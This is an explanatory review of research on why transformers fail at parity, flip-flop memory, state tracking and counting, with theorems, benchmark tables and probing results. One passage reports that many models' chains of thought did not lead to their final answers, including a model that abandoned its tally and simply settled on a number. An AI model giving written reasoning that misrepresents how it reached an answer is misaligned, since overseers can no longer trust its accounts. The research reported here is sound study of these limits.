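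Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that if a transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its parameters will substantially change its predictions on long enough strings. The parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points, which Hahn and Rofin argue makes them hard to reach by training. The same result holds for any function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to string length. Average sensitivity is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, roughly proportional to √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that only reports the first bit.

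Parity is much easier to learn on short strings. Hahn and Rofin got transformers to learn it at fixed lengths, in experiments on strings of up to 30 bits. At 25 bits, the error fell suddenly, just as the model became much more sensitive to small changes in its parameters. That sensitivity increased with string length for parity, but hardly at all for the tasks of computing the majority vote or identifying the first bit.

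The proof also explains why success on short strings does not carry over to long ones. A model that differs very slightly from the exact solution can be right on every string of the training length and still fail on strings that are long enough. So a model that does well on 20 bits but guesses on 200 has not necessarily just memorised the short strings, because a nearly correct general method would fail in the same way.

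The theorem describes what happens as length goes to infinity, so it can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail. It also applies to encoders (transformers that read the whole text at once), and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders, which generate text, have the same limits. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state, learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings.

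### What writing out the steps changes

A chain of thought can supply the running state that a transformer lacks. If the model writes down the parity so far after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step then stays bounded no matter how long the string is. When they trained a transformer to produce these intermediate results, its sensitivity to parameter changes stayed low even at around 300 bits.

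The effect on language models is large. For *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated 250 coin-flip questions, each involving four people with names drawn from the 1,000 most common American first names. Every prompt included worked examples.

| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Steps of at most five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |

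GPT-4o used an average of 17 tokens with the short steps and 52 with the ordinary chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 19 and 135, respectively. Most of the words in the longer answers were therefore unnecessary for this task.

However, four people is a very small test. There are only 16 patterns of flipping and not flipping, so each appeared about 16 times with different names. The standard worked examples also count the flips instead of keeping a running state. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reproduces one with only two names to count, Ka and Sherrie. With 50 names, the model would have to count a long list in one step, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

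Newer models still make mistakes on parity when they answer directly. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model gets every question right with a fixed prompt. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, had a horizon of 4 for parity without tools. It got all 30 strings of one to four bits right but gave the wrong answer for 11000, which has two 1s. A single mistake ends the horizon, so GPT-5.2 may still get most five-bit strings right. The cause of the mistake is also unclear. Models often receive several digits as one token, so GPT-5.2 may have misread the string rather than combined the bits wrongly.

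Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked models whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without a chain of thought, the answers were close to random. To test whether models that wrote out the count had worked out the answer beforehand, they trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in the chain of thought. Its accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so the model could in principle have computed the answer early. The written count therefore seems to produce the answer, although the small network may have missed information stored in a form it could not decode.

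### Remembering one bit

If parity is difficult because many bits matter, a task where only one earlier bit matters should be easy. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested models on such a task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. A flip-flop string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" leaves the stored bit unchanged, and "read" must be followed by the bit most recently stored. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right continuation is 0. A single attention head can find the right bit by looking up the latest "write".

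Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models seemed to learn the task perfectly. But on rarer strings, with either 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions, they made occasional mistakes at unpredictable places. The researchers call these mistakes attention glitches. The error rate differed between training runs that varied only in their random seed, and even between stages of the same run. A small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no mistakes in any of 100 runs with a twentieth of the training data.

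Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Training on the rare kinds of strings worked best by far, and 6 of the 25 models trained this way made no detected errors. Penalising models for spreading their attention too widely reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the resulting models concentrated their attention on the wrong "write" instruction. Diluted attention is therefore at most part of the explanation.

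Small tests usually miss errors this rare. If a model gets one answer in 10,000 wrong, a test with 100 questions has a 99% chance of finding no errors, which is why Liu and colleagues checked more than 300,000 predictions per model. Rare errors can still matter in longer calculations. By the parity formula, a model that misreads 1 bit in 10,000 gives the wrong answer on 9% of strings with 1,000 bits.

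Liu and colleagues suspect that attention glitches also cause some of the reasoning errors that language models make on ordinary text. They did not test this, which they said would be difficult because researchers have too little control over the training data of such models.

### Parity as a first step in tracking order

In the permutation task, a model reads a series of rearrangements of a few objects and must give their final order. A rearrangement is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. The whole series is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, and even otherwise. Knowing the parity of the series rules out half of the possible final orders, which for five objects is 60 out of 120.

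In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on series of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on through the layers. Others computed the parity in the early layers, then used something like the pairing method to find the right order among those remaining.

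Several findings support this distinction. In the parity-first models, a linear probe could read the parity from intermediate layers, well before the full order was available. Some early attention heads in these models also focused on the odd rearrangements. Li and colleagues then ran the models on a series with an altered first step and replaced some activations with those from the original series. In parity-first models, doing this in the middle layers could restore part of the right answer but leave its parity wrong, as expected if the model had already computed the parity separately.

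The two kinds of model also made different mistakes on longer series. Both were almost perfect up to about the training length, after which accuracy dropped steeply. In parity-first models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full order was already wrong, so the fault was in the second stage. In the other models, parity and full order failed at the same length, which was generally longer than in parity-first models. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and initial parameters, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. Training on parity first made models more likely to learn the parity-first method.

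Parity is the easy part here, although Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn it at all. One important difference is that Li and colleagues' models had to give the order after every rearrangement, so they also got feedback on very short series. A model trained only on the final parity of a long string gets no such help. Even with this feedback, the models eventually failed at parity on longer series.

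### Confident mistakes on longer strings

A trained transformer can be both wrong and confident, although Hahn's result suggests that it should become unsure as strings get longer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on parity with strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 training steps. They tested each copy on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits, and compared its score with its perplexity. Perplexity measures how little probability a model gives to the right answers, so lower is better. Researchers often use it to choose between models.

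Perplexity predicted the score well on the short strings, where the correlation between log perplexity and the score was −0.94. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to score better. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

A simplified case from the same paper explains how this can happen. If a model has accuracy a and always gives its preferred answer a probability of c, its log-perplexity is

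L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that guesses, with accuracy a and confidence c both at 0.5, has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 90% confident has a worse log-perplexity of 0.98, because a confident mistake raises log-perplexity far more than a confident right answer lowers it. At 90% confidence, the model would need an accuracy of over 73% to do better than guessing.

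The parity experiment followed only one small model, so we don't know how often this happens elsewhere. But choosing the copy with the best perplexity on long strings would probably have meant choosing a less accurate one. Researchers can easily avoid this on a generated task by measuring accuracy directly at every length.

### What a yes-or-no answer hides

The main weakness of parity as a diagnostic task is that it has only two possible answers, so very different mistakes lead to the same wrong answer. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) lists eight types of error for a 50-step coin-flip problem, from recalling the wrong name to miscopying the final state, and they can't be distinguished from the final answer alone. Misreadings can also cancel out and produce a right answer. With 20 items and a 2% chance of misreading each one, about 5% of all answers are right only for this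 reason.

Accuracy figures have the same problem. GPT-4o's 73.2% on the four-person coin flip fits the formula if it misread each person's action about 9% of the time, but it would get the same score if it knew the answer to 46% of the questions and guessed the rest. These explanations predict different scores on longer lists. With eight people, independent misreadings would reduce accuracy to about 61%, whereas a model that still knew 46% of the answers would stay at 73%. Varying the number of people can therefore help to rule out an explanation, but it can't identify which person the model misread in a particular question. Identifying that person requires the model's written steps, or a question whose answer has more than two possible values.

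## What do mistakes on counting tasks show?

A wrong count can be too high or too low, and by different amounts, whereas a wrong parity answer can only be the other of two options. In the vegetable list, where the right answer is 3, an answer of 2 suggests that the model missed a vegetable and 4 suggests that it included an extra item, while 50 would suggest that it wasn't counting at all. Mistakes can still cancel out, since a model that misses the onion and includes the hammer will answer 3.

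The pattern of errors over many questions can rule out some causes. Suppose a model independently skips each of n items with probability e. It gets the count right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and its answer is too low by ne on average. With 50 items and a 2% chance of skipping each, it is right 36% of the time, 1 too low on average, and 5 or more too low in fewer than 1 answer in 200. Skipping at that rate can't explain an answer that is 100 too low. Skipping would also make accuracy fall slowly as lists get longer. For any e, a list has to get about seven times longer for accuracy to drop from 80% to 20%.

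### Letters, symbols and items

Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires information about the letters within tokens. If a model receives the word as "straw" and "berry", it never gets the ten letters separately, so to count them it must have learned how each token is spelled. A wrong answer could then come from the spelling or from the counting. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), gave five models a spelling test and found that the models reliably encode the spelling of their tokens. Those models' errors are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the spelling, although a model that can spell a word on request may still fail to use the spelling when it counts.

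When a model is asked to count repeated symbols, its tokens may not match the symbols one to one. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses!* that a model may not receive "11111" as five separate tokens. Researchers can put commas between the symbols, which usually gives each symbol its own token but also adds a second kind of token to the sequence.

Common words are usually single tokens, but rare words and random strings break into several, so a model that relied on the number of tokens would overcount them. When the task is to count only some of the items, a model also has to decide which ones belong in the count, which is a separate source of error.

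### Where counting breaks down

The largest study of repeated symbols is Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They gave models sequences such as "a, a, a, a", asked how many times "a" occurs, and told them to return only an integer. They tested each length once, starting from 1, and marked each reply as exactly right or wrong. The models had no tools, so they could not count by running a program.

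A model's counting capacity is, roughly, the longest sequence it still counts correctly more often than not. To estimate it, Dai and Fan try every place to cut the record of replies in two. For a cut after the first k of n lengths, with c₁ right answers before the cut and c₂ after it, the fit is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂),

where p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k) are the accuracies on either side. The capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ for which p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it. They accept the cut only if it improves on a single accuracy for the whole record by more than ln n.

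For example, suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 7 except 4, and wrong at lengths 8 to 12 except 10. The best cut is after 7, where ℓ = −5.37. Using a single accuracy for all lengths gives ℓ = −8.15. The cut therefore improves ℓ by 2.78, just over the required ln 12 = 2.48, so the capacity is 7. Sato's zero-error horizon would be 3, because the model makes its first mistake at length 4. The difference matters in practice because in 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave at least one right answer at a longer length than its first mistake.

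The 296 measurements cover 205 models, many of them tested both with and without reasoning (a chain of thought the model writes before it replies). In 256 measurements, wrong answers determined the measured capacity, which had a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. In most of the other 40, the model ran out of output tokens first, so the result is only a lower bound on its capacity.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
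|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Newer models are not reliably better. Median capacity rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models from 2026, while the median context window (the most text a model can take in) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Without reasoning, capacity fell from 618 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Claude Opus 4.7.

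Accuracy falls abruptly near a model's capacity. Claude Fable 5 has a capacity of 317, and when Dai and Fan pooled five repeat tests and averaged over neighbouring lengths, its accuracy was still 80% at 313 items but below 20% by 345. Across the models they retested, the drop from 80% to 20% typically occurred over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the capacity. If the models went through the items one by one with a small, constant chance of missing each, the same drop would take a sevenfold increase in length, so they are not counting this way.

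The exact figures are less certain than the abrupt drop. Two tests of the same model can give capacities that differ by 20 to 30%, and Dai and Fan don't interpret differences of that size between models. This variation is also a reason not to read much into the smaller differences in the table.

Counting capacity also depends on the symbols used. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 versions of the task, with different letters, Greek and Chinese characters, and separators. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Llama 4 Maverick could count 55 items when each was "a", but only 5 when each was "aa". Even so, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between versions for only 6%. The rest was noise and interaction between model and version. The models' share is large partly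 because the 16 models differ so much. Among six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with more similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% of the variance and differences between versions for 30%.

The number of tokens per item explains little of this variation. It accounted for about 1% of the variation within models across the 176 tests of the 16 models, and about 20% among the six open-weight models. A result for one symbol and separator may therefore not hold for another combination, even when both use the same number of tokens.

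### Answers that are exactly 100 too low

When asked to count beyond their capacity, models make several kinds of error. Many answers are off by one to five. Others are off by a round amount, usually close to 100 or 50. Still others are round numbers that a model gives for many different lengths, and these look like guesses.

Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond the boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297. To test whether the cause was a slip in writing out three-digit numbers, Dai and Fan also asked for the answer in words and as separate digits. The same error accounted for 31 of 62 wrong answers in words and 42 of 58 in separate digits. When they asked only for the last digit, which an error of exactly 100 leaves unchanged, the model was right on 233 of 240 sequences of up to 479 items.

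This error pattern is strong evidence against random skipping, which would also change the last digit. It fits counting in blocks and then miscounting the blocks, although Dai and Fan have not shown that the model does this. Gemini 3.7 Flash also reasons before it answers, so the error may happen in its chain of thought. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that answers immediately, makes a similar error. Its most common wrong answer was exactly 10 too low.

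McCoy and colleagues asked five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) to count the words in a list, and accuracy often rose sharply when the right answer was a multiple of 10. In one example, GPT-4 counted a list of 30 words correctly but failed on a list of 29. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text (0.84, ignoring the sign) than with the number's size (0.70). For Claude 3 the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency had the stronger correlation in every model except Llama 3. Small numbers are also common in text, so the effects of frequency and size are hard to separate, but size alone can't explain the peaks at multiples of 10.

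Their explanation is that a model trained to predict text favours common text even when the task has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

If the model counted perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong number and the second would not matter. But suppose the model cannot distinguish lists of 29 words from lists of 30, and "30" is three times as common in text. It will then give 30 a probability of 75% for both lengths, so its most likely answer will be wrong on lists of 29 and right on lists of 30. A peak in accuracy at 30 may therefore only mean that the model defaults to "30" when its count is uncertain, and researchers should also check its answers for lists of 28, 29 and 31 words. The preference for likely text also appears outside counting. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher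 correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

Later models can count further, but they still tend to give round numbers. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-4 had a capacity of 46, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning had a capacity of 208. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't tell exactly how much the effect of common numbers has weakened. The effect now seems to appear mainly at lengths the model can no longer count accurately.

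### Why reasoning seldom raises the limit

A chain of thought helps a lot on the coin-flip task, but it usually makes no difference for counting identical symbols. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Seven models gained more than half their original capacity, and two lost more than a third.

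Sixteen of the 77 models ran out of output tokens with reasoning on. Some might just have needed more tokens, so Dai and Fan retested all sixteen with four times the limit. Using the new values would change the median gain from 0 to 1. Ten of the sixteen still had no definite capacity, so their true gains could be larger.

The proposed explanation is that a model cannot use its notes to keep its place among identical items. In the coin-flip task, a model can write "after Ka, heads" and then look for the next name. If it writes "47" after an "a", nothing in the prompt identifies the forty-seventh "a". The same models do much better on long tasks with distinct steps. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89 with reasoning, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links like "this word points to that word". GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, carried out 320 steps of a small state machine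 with 97% accuracy.

Copying is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy sequences of up to 448 items exactly, which requires keeping its place among identical symbols. It could in principle number the items as it copied them and so count far beyond 89. Either numbering disrupts the copying, or the model doesn't use this method reliably. Beyond 448 items, it sometimes added hundreds of extra ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash could copy up to 420 items, but it left out blocks of 50 to 200 from longer sequences. A counting program would therefore give the wrong answer if a model had to retype a long sequence into it, and Dai and Fan suggest passing the program a reference to the original text.

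They also examined chains of thought from 117 measurements and used a language model to help sort the 697 that ended in a wrong answer.

| What went wrong | Chains of thought |
|---|---|
| The model counted its own list, which did not match the prompt | 247 |
| It ran out of tokens or never delivered its answer | 195 |
| It slipped in a real count or calculation | 151 |
| It fixed on an answer in advance or did no actual counting | 104 |

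In 434 of the 697 mistakes, the final answer did not follow from the written steps. Some correct answers didn't follow from them either. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a missing step may have been present in the original. Even so, a chain of thought that looks like careful counting is weak evidence that the model got its answer that way.

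### Why averages make counting hard

As with parity, part of the difficulty is that attention heads take averages. Suppose a head attends equally to a start marker and n copies of "a". If s and v are the vectors for the marker and the letter, the output is (s + nv)/(n + 1). One more "a" changes it by

(v − s)/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The change is 1/132 of the difference between the two vectors when n is 10, but about 1/10,000 when n is 100. Many models store activations to only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a change this small.

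Barbero and colleagues proved a related result, which they call representational collapse, for whole transformers. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, the final activations for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. At limited precision the activations eventually become identical, so the model must give the same answer to both, and at least one count is wrong. In Gemma 7B, the difference was already near the limit of precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and in a copying task, adding commas after every third digit kept the activations further apart.

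"Transformers need glasses!" reports tests of Gemini 1.5 on counting and adding up long rows of 1s. The model's most common answer was 100, which the paper interprets as a sign that it was estimating rather than counting. Representational collapse, in which the model's internal representations of two long sequences become nearly identical, can explain why it can't distinguish them. The choice of 100 needs another explanation, such as a preference for common numbers.

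Collapse doesn't fully explain the limits that Dai and Fan measured either. Their sequences alternate between a letter and a separator, so the theorem does not apply directly. In another test, they mixed the target symbol with other items and had six open-weight models answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts those models handled easily when all the items were the same. Models can therefore fail without long runs of identical tokens.

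*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses another problem, which arises with lists of different words. In the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the letter "a" makes up 4 of the 9 tokens. If each possible token has its own direction in the model's activations, at right angles to all the others, one attention head can average the sequence and obtain the shares 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The model then needs only the sequence length to recover the counts. This works if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are possible tokens.

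When a model has fewer dimensions than there are possible tokens, the tokens' directions overlap and each token adds a little to the counts of others. If there are at least twice as many possible tokens as dimensions, some inputs produce an error that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sequence length. The model can avoid this error by attending only to tokens that match the one in the question. With c matches, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the model must turn that weight back into c. This gets harder as c grows, because 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009, while 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that a network that makes this conversion accurately enough must get wider in proportion to the length of the longest sequence it has to handle.

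In small transformers trained to count, errors rose as the number of possible tokens grew beyond the number of dimensions, until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. More layers and attention heads delayed this but did not prevent it. Among four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had more training on code, mathematics or logic, made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, so training matters as well as design.

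Despite these results, transformers can count in principle. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that transformers can express any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. As with parity, training may not find a solution that exists, and the solution may not survive rounding. None of these theories predicts the length at which a particular language model will fail.

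### What happens to the count inside the model

Using linear probes, Dai and Fan could estimate the count from the activations of six open-weight models at every depth they tested. Within each model's capacity, the best probe's rounded estimate was correct 69 to 96% of the time, and in every model accuracy was lower in the last layer than in the early ones. Beyond that capacity, the estimate from the early layers still rose with the true count in five of the models, but at only a third to a half of its earlier rate. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. Some information about size therefore survives in the early layers, but no probe could reliably recover the exact count.

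To test whether the models use this information, the researchers also changed the activations. Altering the probed count at the last token of the prompt almost never changed the answer. Altering it at all the item positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added or removed. The answer hardly changed in the other three, so the evidence that they use this information is only correlational.

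In a third experiment, they replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items of one sequence with those from a sequence of another length, then added more items. If the model carries a running count in those activations, it should continue from the second sequence's count. In tests of 13 to 20 cases per model, gpt-oss-20b continued from exactly that count 77% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 45% and gpt-oss-120b 39%. This is better evidence of a running count than the probes provide, though two of the models continued from that count less than half the time. Other researchers have also found counts inside models that answer wrongly.

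### Does counting predict success on longer tasks?

Dai and Fan chose counting because the total depends on every item and can't be read from any single one. They suggest that long projects are similar, because the next step can depend on everything done so far. To test this, they compared counting capacity with scores on 66 public benchmarks. The most notable match was with the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. Among 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.83, and it was still 0.74 after they controlled for general capability. It also remained significant after they corrected for the number of benchmarks.

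However, the correlation may not be useful for prediction. Adding counting capacity to a measure of general capability improved time-horizon predictions for models from companies left out of the fit, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from clearly negative to clearly positive. The correlation also has exceptions. For example, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes across four Claude Opus models while counting capacity stayed near 600.

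In one test, models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. Without reasoning, models that could count further also tended to track more swaps, with a correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. The correlation fell to 0.31 when Dai and Fan left out the five Anthropic models. In the 13 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning increased the number of swaps they could track by a median factor of 4.6 but barely changed how far they could count. A long task may therefore depend little on the ability that counting measures if the model can keep a clear written record.

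Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. But the first version of their study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, concluded from the counting failures that no model can stably execute simple learned rules. The later tests with chains of links and state machines contradict that conclusion, because models that lost count at around 100 identical letters followed simple rules for 300 steps when each step was distinct.

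## What changes when objects must be classified before they are counted?

Counting identical symbols tests whether a model can keep count, while the object-counting task in BIG-Bench Hard also tests whether it can identify which objects to count. For example, a question might read, "I have a carrot, a violin, two onions, a hammer and a cabbage. How many vegetables do I have?" The model has to decide which objects are vegetables, include each of them once, and add up the quantities to get 4.

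The model may put an object in the wrong class, skip an object or count it twice, or add up the right objects and get the wrong total. The final answer rarely shows which mistake it made. If the correct answer is 4, an answer of 3 could mean that the model skipped the carrot, didn't classify the cabbage as a vegetable, or read "two onions" as one.

### How two mistakes can make a right answer

Suppose a model must count the vegetables in a list of 10 vegetables and 10 other objects. It misclassifies each object independently with probability 0.02 and makes no other mistakes. It classifies all 20 correctly with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so it makes at least one misclassification in about 33% of lists. But its count is wrong in only about 30% of lists, because some errors cancel out, such as leaving out a carrot and including a hammer.

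If the model leaves out X vegetables and includes Y other objects, its count is 10 − X + Y, which is right whenever X = Y. The probability of exactly j mistakes among 10 objects is

P(j) = C(10, j) · 0.02ʲ · 0.98¹⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects out of 10. The probability of a right count is therefore

P(0)² + P(1)² + P(2)² + … = 0.668 + 0.028 + 0.0002 + … = 0.696.

About nine in ten of the wrong counts are off by exactly 1. If the question were instead whether the number of vegetables is even, the same model would be wrong 28% of the time, by the parity formula. This is slightly less often than it miscounts, because missing two onions makes the count 2 too low but leaves the parity right.

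Cancellation matters much more in long lists. With 100 vegetables and 100 other objects, the model would misclassify at least one object in 98% of lists but give the right count in 21%. More than nine in ten of those right counts would result from errors cancelling out.

The mix of objects also affects whether a model tends to overcount or undercount. With 2 vegetables and 18 other objects, the same model's count is 0.32 too high on average, because it has 18 chances to include an object by mistake and only 2 to miss a vegetable. Overcounting therefore doesn't show that a model is too likely to classify objects as vegetables.

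### Asking about each object

Researchers can separate these mistakes by asking the model to label every object as well as give the total. The table shows some possible results for the list with 10 vegetables.

| Labels | Vegetables labelled | Total given | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10 | 11 | The tally |
| A leek labelled "other" | 9 | 9 | The classification |
| A leek labelled "other", a hammer labelled "vegetable" | 10 | 10 | Two classifications, hidden by a right total |
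| A leek labelled "other" | 9 | 10 | The classification and the tally, hidden by a right total |

Each object can also be classified in a separate prompt. If a model classifies the leek correctly there but not in the list, it has the information needed to classify a leek, and something about the list caused the mistake. Neither method shows exactly what happens when the model answers directly, because writing out labels gives it a chain of thought it would not otherwise have.

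A skipped object can also look like a series of misclassifications. If a model skips the third object and gives the fourth object's label in its place, every later label may be one position off. In a randomly ordered list with equal numbers of vegetables and other objects, about half of those labels will then be wrong. Asking the model to repeat each object's name beside its label would reveal the shift.

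### From 2 items to 2,000

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) used both methods in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. "Multi-instance processing" is their term for judging many items in one prompt and combining the results. In seven of their eight tasks, the model counts items: technology stories among news articles, paragraphs in English, mentions of people, odd numbers, positive film reviews, uses of the word "women" in tweets, and paragraphs in which "apple" means the company. In the eighth, it solves simple arithmetic problems and adds up the answers.

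The researchers first gave nine models each item in a separate prompt and kept only the items that all nine got right. They then tested sixteen models on lists of 2 to 2,000 of these items, or up to 200 for the much longer news articles. Only an exactly right total counted as a success.

Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, GPT-5 succeeded 81.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3%. Success rates fell gradually at first as the lists grew. For every task except arithmetic, the average across models stayed above 60% on lists of fewer than 50 items. Beyond 200 items all the models did noticeably worse, and at 2,000 items all of them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

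When Chen and colleagues also asked models to label each item, the models often mislabelled items they had classified correctly individually. The models varied widely in how many labels they got wrong at once.

| Model | Tests with at least one wrong label | Average wrong labels in those tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 35.6% | 54 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.4% | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 5.5 |

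Grok 4 Fast's errors are concentrated in relatively few tests. The model would produce this pattern if it lost its place in the list, but also if it stopped classifying items and filled in labels at random. On lists of more than 100 items, roughly 25% to 45% of failures included both wrong labels and a tallying error.

The models' responses seldom included a warning that a list was too long for the model. They left out some items in 171 of 4,620 tests, nearly always on lists of 500 or more, and suggested working in batches in only 27 of those 171. GPT-5 Nano's responses mentioned the difficulty in 19 of its 28 cases.

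### More items or more text?

Chen and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of text length. They added filler to every item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates at each number of items stayed about the same. They also compared lists made from the longest and shortest items available.

| Comparison | Rank correlation with success |
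|---|---|
| Number of items | −0.61 |
| Length of the prompt | −0.37 |
| Length of the prompt, number of items held fixed | −0.05 to 0.12 |

None of the correlations in the last row is statistically significant. Much of the −0.37 therefore probably reflects the number of items, since longer prompts usually contain more of them.

The evidence that length hardly matters is weaker than it looks from these figures. The number of items varied a thousandfold, but the filler only slightly more than doubled the prompt length. The filler was also unusually easy to ignore, because it consisted of a few short sentences about grass, sky and sun, repeated seven times between markers labelling them irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues found that distractors do more harm when they resemble the relevant material. Differences between tasks may also hide some of the effect of length. The arithmetic problems averaged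 under five words each but were the hardest to combine, so pooling the tasks could make short prompts look harder than they are. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test extremely long prompts.

### Oolong

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that also combines classifying and counting. Its synthetic part uses ten collections of short texts that people or websites had already labelled, such as spam messages, film reviews and news headlines. A program fills a prompt with texts from one collection, adds dates and user IDs, and asks about the whole set. The simplest questions ask which label is most common or how many texts have it. Harder ones cover only certain users or ask how the labels changed over time. The program chooses the mix of labels at random, so knowing that most real messages aren't spam doesn't help.

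The real part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. The questions are about dice rolls and the spells the characters cast, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. A model has to tell an actual roll from talk about a roll, and players sometimes revise an event after it has happened. Because the statistics are public, Bertsch and colleagues checked whether three models could answer 100 questions without the transcripts. The best single run got 6 right.

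For numerical questions in the synthetic part of Oolong, the score is 0.75ᵈ, where d is the difference between the model's answer and the right one. An answer that is off by 1 gets 0.75, and one that is off by 10 gets about 0.06. The model in the example with 20 objects would score about 92% by this measure, although only 70% of its counts are right. Oolong scores are therefore not comparable with the success rates that Chen and colleagues report.

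| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Sandlund (2026) reports more recent scores in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, using newly generated questions for the synthetic part. GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% at 10,000 tokens and 47.9% at 320,000; random answers would score 16%. Each length had only 30 questions, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single score.

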